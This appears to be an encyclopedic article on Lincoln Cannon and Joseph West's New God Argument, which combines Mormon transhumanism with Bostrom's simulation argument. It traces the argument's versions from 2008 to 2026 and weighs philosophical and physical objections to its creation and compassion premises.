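# The New God Argument of Lincoln Cannon and Joseph West

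## What does the New God Argument say, and where did it come from?

The New God Argument is a case for faith in God based on expectations about the future of technology. Lincoln Cannon and Joseph West formulated it in 2008. They reasoned that anyone who trusts humanity to survive and become superhuman should also trust that some other superhuman civilization created our world. They also argued that such civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are, and a compassionate creator may count as God in some religions. Cannon writes in *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026) that the reasoning "doesn't prove that God exists". It implies that a person who rejects God may also have to distrust humanity's potential.

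### The authors and the association

Cannon is an American technologist and philosopher who earned degrees in philosophy (1998) and business (2003) from Brigham Young University, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Lincoln Cannon, MBA*. He co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and served as its president until 2016. Transhumanists want people to use technology ethically to extend human abilities, perhaps so far that our descendants would no longer count as human. The association's members combine this aim with Mormonism, the religious movement Joseph Smith founded in New York in 1830. In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015), Cannon described the association as the largest network of religious transhumanists, with hundreds of members, and summed up its outlook as the idea that humanity should learn to be compassionate creators.

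The session chair says in the recording of the first presentation, *The New God Argument* (Cannon and West), that West had studied accounting and philosophy at the University of Utah and was working towards a doctorate in sociology at the University of Arizona. Chris Bradford, the third presenter, joined Cannon and West on the evening of 8 August 2008 to finish preparing the talk. The next day the three gave it to about fifty people at the Sunstone symposium, a conference on Mormonism in Salt Lake City. In *Evolution of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2019) recalled being fairly nervous.

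### A simulation and a sermon

Half of the argument adapts a piece of secular philosophy. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three statements is true. The website Rational Faiths paraphrases them roughly as follows:

- Almost all civilizations at our level die out before they are able to simulate civilizations.
- Almost none of the civilizations that reach that ability have any interest in simulating their ancestors.
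- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The list is based on the idea that a civilization able to run one detailed simulation of the past could run a great many, and the simulated people would then far outnumber the original ones. Cannon introduced this idea to the 2008 audience with the examples of flight simulators, SimCity and Second Life. Cannon said that if such worlds keep getting more detailed, the word "simulation" will eventually no longer describe them or the apparently sentient persons in them. A civilization that made many worlds as detailed as its own would then have to admit that its own world was more likely to be a made one than the single unmade one.

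Bostrom left open which of the three statements is true, but Cannon and West ruled out extinction and lack of interest, which leaves the conclusion that our world was created. They also replaced "simulate" with the broader word "create", so that the argument would also cover civilizations that reshape planets or start new universes. When a listener asked whether simulation and creation were the same thing, Cannon answered that any process would serve, even making the world out of bubblegum, if that were feasible.

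The wider word suits the argument's other source, Mormon doctrine. Joseph Smith taught in an 1844 sermon that "God himself was once as we are now, and is an exalted man," and told the congregation that they had to learn to be gods themselves, as all gods had done before them. Mormons call this exaltation, and the older Christian term for humans becoming as God is theosis. In Cannon's summary of this theology, God found existing minds and matter, organized a world out of chaos under laws that already held, and was not the first to become God. The result is a succession of creators, each of whom grew up in a world with its own history, much like Bostrom's simulators, who may themselves be living in a simulation.

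Cannon noticed the likeness between the simulation argument and belief in God before the New God Argument existed. Cannon (2007), in *Simulation Argument and Synthetic Worlds without End*, quoted a journalist's suggestion that our designer might be a virtual being inside a still more advanced computer, and compared it with the apostle Paul's claim that we are the offspring of God. Two months later, Cannon was watching a television item on the simulation argument when his sons came over to listen. Cannon (2007), in *God Created the World with a Computer?*, reported that he told them God may have created the world with a computer, and that the eldest said this made sense.

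### Gods from within nature

Traditional arguments for God try to establish an all-powerful being who made everything from nothing, or a first cause that has no cause. The Sunstone speakers wanted to argue for neither. West explained why at the start of the talk, which Cannon (2008) transcribed in *The New God Argument Begins*. West said that a Mormon who argues on those terms has already conceded the main point, because accepting them means accepting the dogmas from which Smith's revelations were meant to free believers. He compared this to Paul's insistence that gentile converts need not become Jews before becoming Christians. The speakers were content to be called as atheistic as Richard Dawkins about a creator from nothing, and would argue instead for "emergent Gods that organize worlds according to existing laws".

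West said that he and Cannon first wrote the argument for secular people, to show them that assumptions common in their own circles point towards beings that would qualify as gods in many faiths. For that reason, they used religious words only in the titles of the six parts and left them out of the reasoning. West thought the argument could also help Mormons by giving their faith a rational grounding and improving their conversation with the secular world.

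Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist and best-known of the "new atheists", helped inspire the New God Argument. In *Inspired by Richard Dawkins and The God Delusion*, Cannon (2010) described reading Dawkins's book in 2007 against the advice of friends, drawing a big red circle on one page and labelling it "THE MORMON GOD". Cannon began a four-part review but stopped editing it because the work had led to something more interesting, the reasoning that became the New God Argument. That reasoning also changed his beliefs. For years he had been agnostic about what he called "extraterrestrial humanoid deities" and accepted that humans might be the first to become gods. After 2007 he thought the chance of humans being first was vanishingly small.

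The 2008 talk ended with a long quotation from the same book. In it, Dawkins wrote that alien civilizations with powers that would look godlike to us very probably exist, but that they differ from gods because they evolved from something simpler. He added that even the programmers of a simulated universe would have to come from somewhere. Cannon replied that Mormons call such a development "eternal progression" and call the beings who undergo it God. The reply is fair on the question of origins, since the Mormon God has just the kind of history that Dawkins thought disqualified an alien from being a god. The quotation supports the rest of the argument much less, because Dawkins said only that he could not think how to disprove the idea of a simulated universe, and he offered no opinion on whether godlike aliens would be kind.

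### Version 4.0

The current version has five assumptions and three deductions. By a superhuman civilization Cannon means a descendant of a human-like civilization whose intelligence exceeds that of its ancestors in every way. A singleton is a single agent or authority that holds all decisive power in a civilization. In paraphrase, Cannon assumes the following:

- Courage: our human civilization probably will not become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman one.
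- Alignment: either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will centralize power in a singleton, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
- Decentralization: as a superhuman civilization we probably will decentralize power.
- Simulation: either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
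- Fecundity: as a superhuman civilization we probably will create many such worlds.

The deductions work by elimination. The possibilities in the Compassion Argument are extinction, a singleton and compassion. Courage rules out extinction and Decentralization rules out the singleton, leaving compassion. The possibilities in the Creation Argument are extinction, a superhuman civilization that abstains from making worlds, and a created world. Courage again rules out extinction and Fecundity rules out abstinence, leaving a created world. Cannon calls the conjunction of these two results the God Conclusion.

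Both halves of the argument depend on Courage, so a reader who expects humanity to die out soon can accept every other assumption without having to accept either conclusion. Without Fecundity, the argument still supports the conclusion about compassion but not the one about a creator. Without Decentralization, the reverse is true. Courage, Decentralization and Fecundity are all statements about what we will do, while the conclusions are about other civilizations, and one of them concerns an event that would lie in our past. Only Alignment and Simulation connect the two subjects, and Cannon gives a short reason for each. For Alignment, the reason is that a decentralized superhuman civilization would depend on cooperation "at extents practically indistinguishable from compassion". For Simulation, it is that if civilizations create many worlds with emulated histories, those histories will vastly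 outnumber the rest, so ours is probably one of them.

For the statements about our own future, Cannon gives a different kind of reason, which he calls practical and moral. The 2008 talk has the fullest account of these reasons, under the older name "faith position". Cannon said that if astronomers found an asteroid that would destroy all life on Earth in five years, some people would despair and others would wait for a miracle, but most would start building something to deflect it, thereby treating survival as achievable. He also argued that some truths depend on our making them true, as timber at a dock becomes a ship only if somebody trusts that it can and starts work. The examples make a good case for effort under uncertainty, but a weaker case that survival is *probable*, which is what the assumption states. The crew of a deflection mission could work just as hard if the odds of success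 were one in ten. Cannon concedes that the assumption may be false, and told the 2008 audience that there is no shared basis for continuing with anyone unwilling to adopt it.

The New God Argument concludes that our world was created by another civilization, one that became superhuman before our world began. Our own future matters only as evidence of what such civilizations do. Versions from 2015 called the creator "superintelligent posthumanity", which led to a common misreading that our own descendants would travel back in time and make us. In a note with version 3.2, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Cannon admitted the confusion but had no better phrase to offer. In version 4.0, he tried to avoid it by writing "a superhuman civilization" instead.

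### From 2008 to 2026

The transcript of the Sunstone talk shows that the argument dates to 2008, though some accounts date it to 2010. In the talk, Cannon says that a NASA robot had verified water on Mars "last week", which fits the Phoenix lander's result of 31 July 2008. The Polish scholar Marek Wójtowicz, who analysed the argument formally, gives the later date in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument For Faith in God* (2025), where he treats a text that Cannon put online in 2010 as its first appearance.

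Cannon (2010), in *New God Argument Version 2.0*, revised the argument and set it out in numbered steps for the Society for Mormon Philosophy and Theology. Cannon used the same wording that October in a conference speech, Cannon (2010), in *Trust in Posthumanity and the New God Argument*. Cannon numbers the versions out of habit as a software engineer, and a new number generally goes with a major talk or publication. Cannon (2015), in *New God Argument Version 3.1*, announced the text in the journal *Theology and Science*, and Cannon (2015), in *Archive June 2015*, listed version 3.2 two months later. Cannon (2016), in *Archive 2016*, lists version 3.3 without a month. Cannon presented version 3.4 at Sunstone on 3 August 2019 and posted it in September, as Cannon (2019), in *Archive September 2019*, records.

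| Version | Date | Where it appeared | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | August 2008 | Sunstone symposium | Six parts: Faith Position, Angel Argument, Creation Argument and three Charity Arguments |
| 2.0 | March 2010 | Society for Mormon Philosophy and Theology | One Benevolence Argument in place of the three Charity Arguments; "posthumans" in place of "advanced civilizations" |
| 2.0 in print | 2012 | Chapter in *Parallels and Convergences*, edited by Scott Howe and Richard Bushman | First publication in a book |
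| 3.0 | May 2014 | Cannon's website | An experimental version without the Angel Argument; the name "Compassion Argument" |
| 3.1 | April 2015 | *Theology and Science* | Close to 2.0 again, still without the Angel Argument |
| 3.2 | June 2015 | A new website for the argument | A short summary for each part; "decentralized" added to the Compassion Argument |
| 3.3 | 2016 | Cannon's website, later three edited books | "Superhumanity" in place of "superintelligent posthumanity" |
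| 3.4 | August 2019 (talk), September 2019 (post) | Sunstone symposium, Cannon's website | Simpler wording of the Compassion Argument |
| 4.0 | July 2026 | Cannon's website | "Courage" in place of "Faith"; "civilization" throughout; the singleton named |

Cannon maintains that the new wording in version 4.0 does not change the intended meaning. The Compassion Argument has changed the most, while the Creation Argument has kept the same structure since 2008. The largest cut was the Angel Argument.

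### The Angel Argument

In this part of the 2008 talk, Cannon told the audience that the universe is almost fourteen billion years old and that, if our galaxy is typical, the visible universe holds over forty sextillion stars (a four followed by twenty-two zeros). Unless planets like Earth are extremely improbable, there has been time and room for many of them. Yet the search for extraterrestrial intelligence has found no reproducible message. If advanced civilizations are rare, something must stop nearly all lifeless matter from developing into one, and writers on the subject call this the great filter. It might be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilizations like ours nearly always destroy themselves.

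Cannon turned this into another three-way choice: basic life is improbable, or we will probably go extinct before becoming advanced, or advanced civilizations are probable. Bostrom had recently written that he hoped the Mars probes would find nothing, because life on a neighbouring planet would suggest that life starts easily and that the filter is still to come. Cannon argued instead that if life turns out to be common, we have a moral responsibility to keep trusting that we will survive, which leaves the option that advanced civilizations are out there. He suggested that nobody has seen them because their dealings with us might be indiscernible from magic, and that they might be among the causes of experiences that people have interpreted as religious. A member of the audience asked what any of it had to do with angels. The logic did not depend on them, but Cannon had wanted religious names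 for all the parts, for aesthetic reasons.

The three options do not cover every case. Microbes could be common and intelligence very rare, in which case the filter lies behind us, we may well survive, and the galaxy is still empty of other intelligent life. Cannon mentions the step from simple life to complex species in his talk but leaves it out of the formal choice. Version 2.0 replaces the talk's "basic life forms" with "prehumans", which leaves fewer cases uncovered but requires a stronger assumption, since a microbe on Mars would no longer be enough to support it.

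Cannon dropped the Angel Argument for another reason. In *New God Argument Version 3.0*, Cannon (2014) called its conclusion redundant with that of the Creation Argument. For the purpose of reaching God it more or less is, because if a superhuman civilization probably created our world, then at least one has probably existed. But the two conclusions were never quite equivalent. The Angel Argument was meant to show that such civilizations already exist, whereas a creator might have died out since, a possibility Cannon allowed when a listener raised it in 2008. It also used astronomy and biology to argue independently that anyone superhuman exists at all. Since 2014 that claim has rested entirely on what we expect our descendants to do with their power to make worlds.

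## Does it follow that our world was probably created?

The Creation Argument takes its arithmetic from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, compared the number of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations with the number who do not. An "ancestor simulation" reproduces the mental history of a whole civilization up to the point where it becomes posthuman, so it contains about as many people as the original history did. The population therefore cancels out, and the share of people who live in simulations is

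x / (x + 1)

where x is the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, times the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, times the average number that each of these runs.

Suppose one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then the average number of simulations per civilization is x = 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and the share of worlds that are simulated is 100/101, or about 99%. The share would fall to a half if only one civilization in a million both became posthuman and ran simulations.

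A million simulations would be a small project by Bostrom's estimates. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second using designs that engineers already understand. Bostrom estimated that simulating every human brain in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, assuming 100 billion people who each live fifty years. (His inputs give about ten times as many, but he allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude.) Simulating the surroundings would add little, because the simulators would need to include only what the inhabitants might notice and could leave out, for example, the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.

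### From the share to one's own case

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to go from the share of people who are simulated to how confident a person should be of being simulated. If 60% of people carried a stretch of DNA with no visible effect, someone who had never been tested for it should be 60% confident of carrying it. Similarly, someone who knows that 99% of people with human experiences live in simulations, and has no evidence about their own case, should be 99% confident of living in one.

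The count also requires that computers can be conscious. Bostrom assumes only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. Anyone who thinks only living brains can have experiences should count no simulated people.

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out a conflict between the indifference principle and Bostrom's reliance on science for the claim that computers can become powerful enough to run the simulations. The principle applies only if we have no evidence about whether we live in a simulation, and hence no evidence that we have real human hands. Yet our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about the physical limits of computing. Birch notes that Brian Weatherson had made a similar point in 2003, and that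 Bostrom agreed that the principle applies only before people take their other evidence into account.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that if we live in a simulation, simulations exist and the third alternative is true. If we do not, our evidence about computers is sound and the usual reasoning applies. Birch had already considered a reply of this kind and found two gaps. Our being in a simulation would not show that most people are, since our simulators might have enough computing power to simulate only a few. The reply also no longer determines how confident we should be. Birch changes the DNA example so that only non-carriers reliably learn the true share of carriers. Someone who hears "60%" then cannot adopt 60% confidence that they are a carrier, because the figure is reliable only if they are not one. In the same way, our measurements of what computers can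 do are reliable only if we are not in a simulation. Bostrom's reply leaves open the possibility that we are in a simulation, but it does not restore the 99%.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the richness and coherence of our experiences are some evidence against simulation. He says most programs that generated a simulated scenario would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences, and we can't assume that anyone running them would want coherent ones. His argument is weaker against Cannon, who assumes that superhumans would make worlds that emulate their own history.

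Bostrom's formula is also mathematically flawed because it applies one average population to all civilizations. Suppose two civilizations become posthuman. One had 100 billion people before becoming posthuman and simulates its history a thousand times, which produces 100 trillion simulated people. The other had 100 quadrillion people and simulates nobody. The formula puts the share of simulated people at 99.8%, but the true share is about 0.1%. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A patch for the simulation argument*, proposed two repairs. One assumes that the stage before posthumanity does not differ vastly in length between civilizations. The other uses our position in history to count only people whose experiences resemble ours. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, identifies mistakes in both repairs and proves corrected versions with much less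 impressive conclusions. In *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator*, Cannon (2025) restated Bostrom's formula with a single average population, so the New God Argument needs a repair too.

### The energy objection

Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that the energy a simulation would require makes it nearly impossible that we live in one. Cannon writes in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025) that Vazza combined theoretical limits on the energy needed for computation with estimates of the energy available from astronomical sources. Vazza concluded that even black holes used as computers could not run a low-resolution simulation in real time.

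Bostrom replies that Vazza assumes a complete simulation, whereas simulators would only have to convince the people inside. According to Cannon, Vazza also considered reduced simulations, so this reply does not fully answer the paper. Cannon objects that nobody knows the minimum that conscious experience requires, that reversible computing might let error correction use less energy, and that a superintelligence might draw energy from stars or rotating black holes in ways that Vazza left out. These are good reasons to doubt that such simulations are "impossible", but Cannon does not offer a competing calculation.

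Bostrom can also reply that the universe in which our simulators live might have different physics and allow far more powerful computers. Cannon rejects this reply because the more that universe's physics differs from ours, the less it implies about our own potential. The New God Argument is an inference from what our descendants will do to what someone else did, so it works only if the creators have powers that our descendants could also have.

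In an earlier physics objection, Ringel and Kovrizhin argued in 2017 that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, which led some media to report that scientists had disproved the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom answers that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the readings on our instruments. Both physics objections concern only computers, not whether a civilization could seed a planet with life or start a universe.

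### From three alternatives to one

Even if Bostrom's argument is sound, it leaves extinction, abstinence and simulation all open. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among them, which gives about a one-third chance that we live in a simulation. He now assigns this a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas remarks that the simulation argument is, strictly speaking, not an argument that we are simulated, though it suggests such an argument. Cannon gets from "perhaps" to "probably" by adding the Courage and Fecundity Assumptions. Without them, according to Birch's formal version of the argument, someone who is 70% confident that either extinction or abstinence is the general rule need be only about 30% confident of living in a simulation.

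Timothy Killian has objected to Cannon's use of the simulation argument, saying that Bostrom's reasoning doesn't establish which of its alternatives is true and that it concerns civilizations in general rather than ours. Cannon (2008) had already conceded the first point in *Generalized Simulation Argument*, where he wrote that such arguments establish only that at least one of the alternatives is true. He chooses among them based on his assumptions about our future, which a reader may reject.

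Killian's other objection is correct about the formula, which averages over all civilizations. But Bostrom's abstract does mention us, listing as one alternative that "the human species is very likely to go extinct" before becoming posthuman. Bostrom then concludes that, unless we live in a simulation now, there is no significant chance that we will become posthumans who run ancestor simulations. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a draft of the same paper, Bostrom (2001) called the belief in such a chance a "transhumanist dogma".

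Applying the average to our own case assumes that we are not special. Bostrom reasons that if almost no civilizations survive, we have no grounds for expecting to be an exception. Cannon builds this assumption into his formula with two indifference principles, one for our chance of surviving and one for our chance of choosing to make worlds. Evidence that civilizations like ours usually survive would then make it more likely both that we will survive and that possible creators did. But Cannon also defends trust in our future because it will lead us to work for success and so make success more likely. If we succeed because of that effort, our success is weak evidence that anyone succeeded before us, unless other civilizations tend to make the same effort.

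Brian Eggleston also objected that our descendants cannot have made our world, so only an earlier civilization could have, and we might be the first. In *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation*, Cannon (2025) answered that if one civilization achieves a feasible and useful technology, others in similar conditions probably have achieved it or will. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and people on different continents invented farming and writing independently. These examples support the idea that feasible things tend to happen more than once, but they do not show that any civilization has already created a world. Because Cannon says "or will", his claim could hold even if every other civilization came after ours.

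Cannon later wrote Eggleston's version as a formula with a fourth alternative, that ours is the first or only human world. Cannon's own version assumes this alternative is false. His online calculator lets users of the Eggleston model choose the probability that earlier human-like civilizations existed, but fixes it at 1 in the Cannon models.

Bostrom has a better answer, at least for simulations. People in a simulated twenty-first century cannot tell which generation they belong to. If everyone guesses that they live in a very early one, almost everyone will be wrong.

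### From simulating to creating

Cannon also changes Bostrom's argument by counting worlds made by any method. His main examples are terraforming (making a planet habitable and seeding it with life) and "cosmoforming" (starting a new universe). Cannon set out this extension in April 2008 and asked Bostrom to confirm that the simulation argument could be generalized. Bostrom responded by adding to his FAQ.

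In the current version of that list, Bostrom grants that the formal structure can in principle apply more widely. For each application, he adds, one would have to check whether the facts support it and whether the result is of interest. A terraforming argument that matched the simulation argument exactly would need several assumptions that he calls potentially problematic:

- Civilizations cannot directly detect whether someone terraformed their planet.
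- Each civilization that terraforms does so to a large number of planets.
- Creatures similar to us evolve on those planets.

Bostrom also notes that inhabitants of a terraformed planet could work out the age of their universe, which might limit how many earlier civilizations had time to terraform on a large scale. He calls applying the argument to the creation of new universes "straightforward" but expects to learn less from it, since it would be no great surprise if even the most advanced civilization could not create a universe. He accepts the form of Cannon's extension but says that the individual applications have to be "evaluated on their merits".

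Terraforming gives only weak support to the conclusion that our world was probably created. Earth took about four and a half billion years to produce us, and the universe is less than fourteen billion years old. If other planets develop at a similar pace, there has been time for about three generations of civilizations, including the original one and ours. Simulators don't face this limit, because a simulated history need not take as long as the original. The indifference principle is also harder to apply to a terraformed planet, since its geology and fossils might contain evidence of how life began there. Even if someone seeded the Earth, the universe around it might not have been created.

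Life in a new universe would be more like our own experience. Its inhabitants would see only their own cosmic history and could not tell how late they came in their creators' history. But nobody knows whether a civilization could start any universes, or how many, whereas Bostrom derived the number of possible simulations from known designs for computers. It is also unclear whether a new universe would produce people like us.

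Physical worlds avoid some of the objections to simulation. Their inhabitants would have real hands, so Birch's conflict does not arise, and nobody has to suppose that computers can be conscious. Cannon's formula adds the number of computed worlds to the number made by other means, so the total is large if either number is. This addition is legitimate, and it lets someone who rejects simulation still accept creation. But the conclusion would then depend on the number of worlds made by other means, which nobody can estimate.

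### Would superhumans make many worlds?

In the 2008 talk, Cannon argued that our superhuman descendants would make many worlds with histories like ours, which is now the Fecundity Assumption. He pointed out that people already build increasingly detailed simulated worlds, do research on settling space, and study how our universe formed. He found it hard to imagine that an advanced civilization would be unable to make worlds by any method, and even harder to imagine that all such civilizations would choose not to.

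Wójtowicz regards Cannon's reasons as no more than "tentative futuristic visions". He also thinks the step from our making worlds to someone having made ours belongs to science fiction rather than science. In *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* (2025), Cannon agreed that he should connect his assumptions more closely to the scientific and philosophical literature and explain recursive creation in more detail, but he gave no new reason to expect that superhumans would make many worlds.

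Bostrom's discussion of abstinence gives Cannon better support. For almost no advanced civilization to run ancestor simulations, their development would have to converge strongly. They might all decide that such simulations are immoral because the inhabitants suffer, but they would then have to enforce a ban on all their members. The inhabitants' suffering would also bear on whether whoever made our world was compassionate. Or civilizations might all lose interest, if simulating their ancestors taught them nothing and they had easier ways to enjoy themselves. Others have suggested that civilizations would abstain for fear that their own simulators would shut them down. One reply, in a comment on the website *The Simulation Argument*, is that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilizations went ahead.

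The counting argument therefore requires much less than the Fecundity Assumption. In the worked example, 99% of people live in simulations even though only one posthuman civilization in a hundred runs any. Even if Wójtowicz is right that superhumans probably would not make many worlds, most people could still live in created ones.

The conclusion that our world was created raises a more serious problem for the Fecundity Assumption. Bostrom points out that if simulated civilizations ran simulations of their own, the original simulators would need far more computing power and might step in to stop them. Most civilizations would then live in simulations and never run any. Even if nobody stepped in, most worlds would still create none. Suppose that one original world makes a million others, and each of those makes a million more. There are then about a trillion worlds, and only about one in a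 million has made any others. Further generations do not change that ratio. If the total number of worlds is finite and our world is a typical created one, we probably will not create many worlds, which contradicts the assumption. Cannon could avoid this by supposing that creation never ends or that our world is unusual, but his own reasoning treats us as typical.

### The first civilization

In Bostrom's formula, some people always live in worlds that nobody made. The "+ 1" in x/(x + 1) stands for them, so the share of simulated people can approach 100% but never reach it. In the worked example, one person in 101 lives in an original world. Those people could follow every step of the Creation Argument and reach a false conclusion, even though they reasoned as well as everyone else.

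Cannon and West can accept this because they claim only that a superhuman civilization *probably* created our world, and they never argued for a first cause. A civilization that evolved without a creator, became superhuman and then made worlds could still be one of the natural gods they had in mind. Bostrom likewise describes simulators as natural beings, subject to the laws of their own level of reality and possibly finite. Cannon and West do not try to explain why there was a world in which the first civilization could evolve.

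There may not have been a first civilization. Bostrom finds it somewhat unclear whether the levels of reality must "bottom out", and Joseph Smith's teaching that all gods before us had to learn to be gods suggests a series with no beginning. But if the series contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated people, the share of simulated people is undefined. For infinite worlds, Bostrom proposes measuring a density instead, in an expanding region around the computer that ultimately runs our simulation at the bottom level of reality. He suggests this rule could be adapted to a series with no bottom level, but does not explain how.

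## Would superhuman creators be more compassionate than we are?

The Creation Argument leaves open whether a civilization that created our world would love us or be indifferent to us, so Cannon and West needed separate reasoning about the creators' character. Their main idea is that great power endangers those who hold it, so civilizations that survive with it have probably become kinder. This part of the New God Argument has had ten formulations since 2008, which differ over why superhumans would be compassionate and towards whom.

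### The three Charity Arguments

West presented three Charity Arguments at Sunstone, beginning with the one he thought weakest. According to the Charity Argument from Angels, any advanced civilization within reach of us could stop our progress, just as a person could destroy an anthill in the back yard. Since we are still progressing, any such civilizations must be at least benevolent enough to leave us alone. This is a very low minimum, because people who leave an anthill alone have usually not noticed it or do not care what the ants do.

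Most later versions derive from the Charity Argument from Faith. In Cannon's transcript of the talk, West traced the history of weapons from the first spears, which he dated to five million years ago. Fire-hardened points came 4.5 million years later, he said, but less than a thousand years separated gunpowder from the nuclear bomb. Defences had not kept up, since Kevlar vests protect only parts of the body and nothing protects anyone from a nuclear explosion. West then asked the audience to imagine a weapon that cost a few dollars and could destroy the planet. If people were only as benevolent as they are now, he said, it would bring "almost certain doom". He concluded that any civilization that survives such technology must be more benevolent than ours. He added that benevolence does not guarantee survival, because a benevolent civilization could still be unlucky.

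The Charity Argument from Creation is about how creators treat what they create. Bostrom suggested that a civilization that makes many worlds suspects that its own world was created too, and so might expect its creator to reward or punish its behaviour. West used this suggestion but found parental love a more persuasive motive, since people treat their children well mainly because they love them. He concluded that, with either motive, our creators probably treat us at least as well as they hope their own creators will treat them.

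Even a civilization that nobody created could not be sure it had no creator, so it too would have some reason to be careful. But fear of a creator encourages kindness only in those who think their creator wants kindness. A civilization that emulates its own history will remember a past full of suffering that nobody stopped, and it might conclude that its creator does not mind suffering very much.

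### From benevolence to the singleton

In March 2010 Cannon kept only the argument about weapons, which he thought best suited to formal treatment, and renamed it the Benevolence Argument. This simplified the reasoning, because the other two Charity Arguments relied on the conclusions of the Angel and Creation Arguments. It also removed the only argument about how creators treat their creations.

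When a pseudonymous Mormon critic, Vblogger, pointed to the ethical failings of modern people, Cannon (2010) replied in *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument* that benevolence need not increase in everyone, only "on the whole and among the empowered". In *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, Cannon (2013) called the argument a probabilistic generalization and allowed that evil superintelligence might arise from time to time, or even persist.

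In the experimental version 3.0 of 2014, Cannon instead assumed that posthumans would cultivate compassion "by connecting experientially with" their creations, and concluded that posthumans are probably more compassionate towards us than we can imagine. This restored the concern for created beings that the 2010 version had lost. But Cannon made this shared experience part of the Faith Assumption, so readers had to accept most of the conclusion at the start.

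Version 3.1, in 2015, returned to destructive capacity but no longer compared weapons with defences. It required only that posthumans would have more destructive capacity than we do. Two months later, version 3.2 added "decentralized". In his note for the IEET, Cannon explained that a civilization could in theory concentrate enormous destructive power in a few hands without needing more cooperation or compassion, though he thought this unlikely. This was the most important correction in the series, since a tyrant who owned all the weapons would have satisfied the earlier wording. Version 3.4 replaced "destructive capacity" with "power".

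Version 4.0 calls the tyrant's case the Singleton Hypothesis and rules it out with the Decentralization Assumption. In version 3.4, the question was whether superhumans would have more decentralized power than we have. In version 4.0, it is only whether they will centralize or decentralize power. It is unclear which of these would describe a world of five rival empires, each ruling its own people absolutely.

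Cannon describes all nine older forms as, to varying degrees, "weaker special cases of the new formulation". This is reasonable for versions 3.2 and 3.3, because destructive capacity is one kind of power. It is wrong about the Benevolence Argument, which covered every survivor whose weapons had outgrown its defences, including the tyrant. Version 4.0 excludes the tyrant, so its claim is narrower than the old one and corrects it. The Charity Argument from Creation and version 3.0 reach a different conclusion, about how a creator treats its creations, which does not follow from the claim that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are. The versions do share the broader idea that those who hold great power must have restrained themselves in using it.

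### From shared power to compassion

*New God Argument Version 3.4* (Cannon 2019) gives Cannon's fullest explanation of why spreading power would lead to compassion. He begins with two hypotheses from research on artificial intelligence. One is that we cannot infer a mind's ultimate goals from its intelligence, so superhumans would not be kind merely because they were clever. The other is that minds with very different goals will still want many of the same resources, so they will meet and have to choose between conquest and cooperation. Cannon uses game theory to argue that minds of roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate. As everyone's power grows, so does the harm each can do, and survival requires more cooperation. Cannon says that, in the limit, this cooperation would be indistinguishable from compassion.

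In 2008 West treated survival as a filter that removes civilizations without enough benevolence. In 2019 Cannon instead treated compassion as the effect of an incentive, and said that the argument need not be about a feeling. The incentive gives people a reason not to attack anyone who can retaliate, which is much less than most people mean by compassion.

Fear could also keep a civilisation from destroying itself. In his October 2010 talk, Cannon said that benevolence explains how we have survived for decades without a practical defence against nuclear weapons, though he granted that self-interest encourages benevolence. Fear of retaliation would explain the same restraint without any benevolence.

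West's cheap weapon creates a further difficulty. As long as only a few governments can destroy the world, it may be enough for benevolence to increase "among the empowered". Once that power is widely spread, the empowered include everyone. Suppose that a billion people each own a weapon that could end civilization, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in a given year. On average, a thousand people would try every year. To survive, this civilization would need more than a modest increase in kindness. It would need almost perfect restraint from everybody, or an authority strong enough to stop the exceptions, and such an authority might well be a singleton. As decentralized power becomes more dangerous, its survivors must have more compassion, but a civilization also becomes less likely to both survive and stay decentralized, as Cannon's argument requires.

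Most of the reasons Cannon gives for expecting decentralization are reasons for wanting it. In *Compassion Argument*, an index of his articles on the subject, he calls decentralization essential to making a thriving future more probable and says that oppression is easy to find where power is concentrated. A reader can agree with both statements and still expect power to become concentrated.

Timothy Killian objects that extinction, a singleton and compassion may not be the only possible outcomes. Defences might catch up with weapons, an alternative listed in the 2008 and 2010 versions of the argument but not in later ones. Rival powers might deter each other indefinitely. Distance might also protect people. In HedWeb's *Objections*, the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce expects that within a century or two, colonies beyond Earth will make it impossible for a nuclear war or a pandemic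 to wipe out intelligent life. Cannon presents Alignment as an assumption rather than a logical truth, so he needs these alternatives to be improbable but doesn't have to show that they are impossible. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) doubted that a dystopian civilization could last, but said he was "still divided" over whether we could become posthuman without growing more benevolent.

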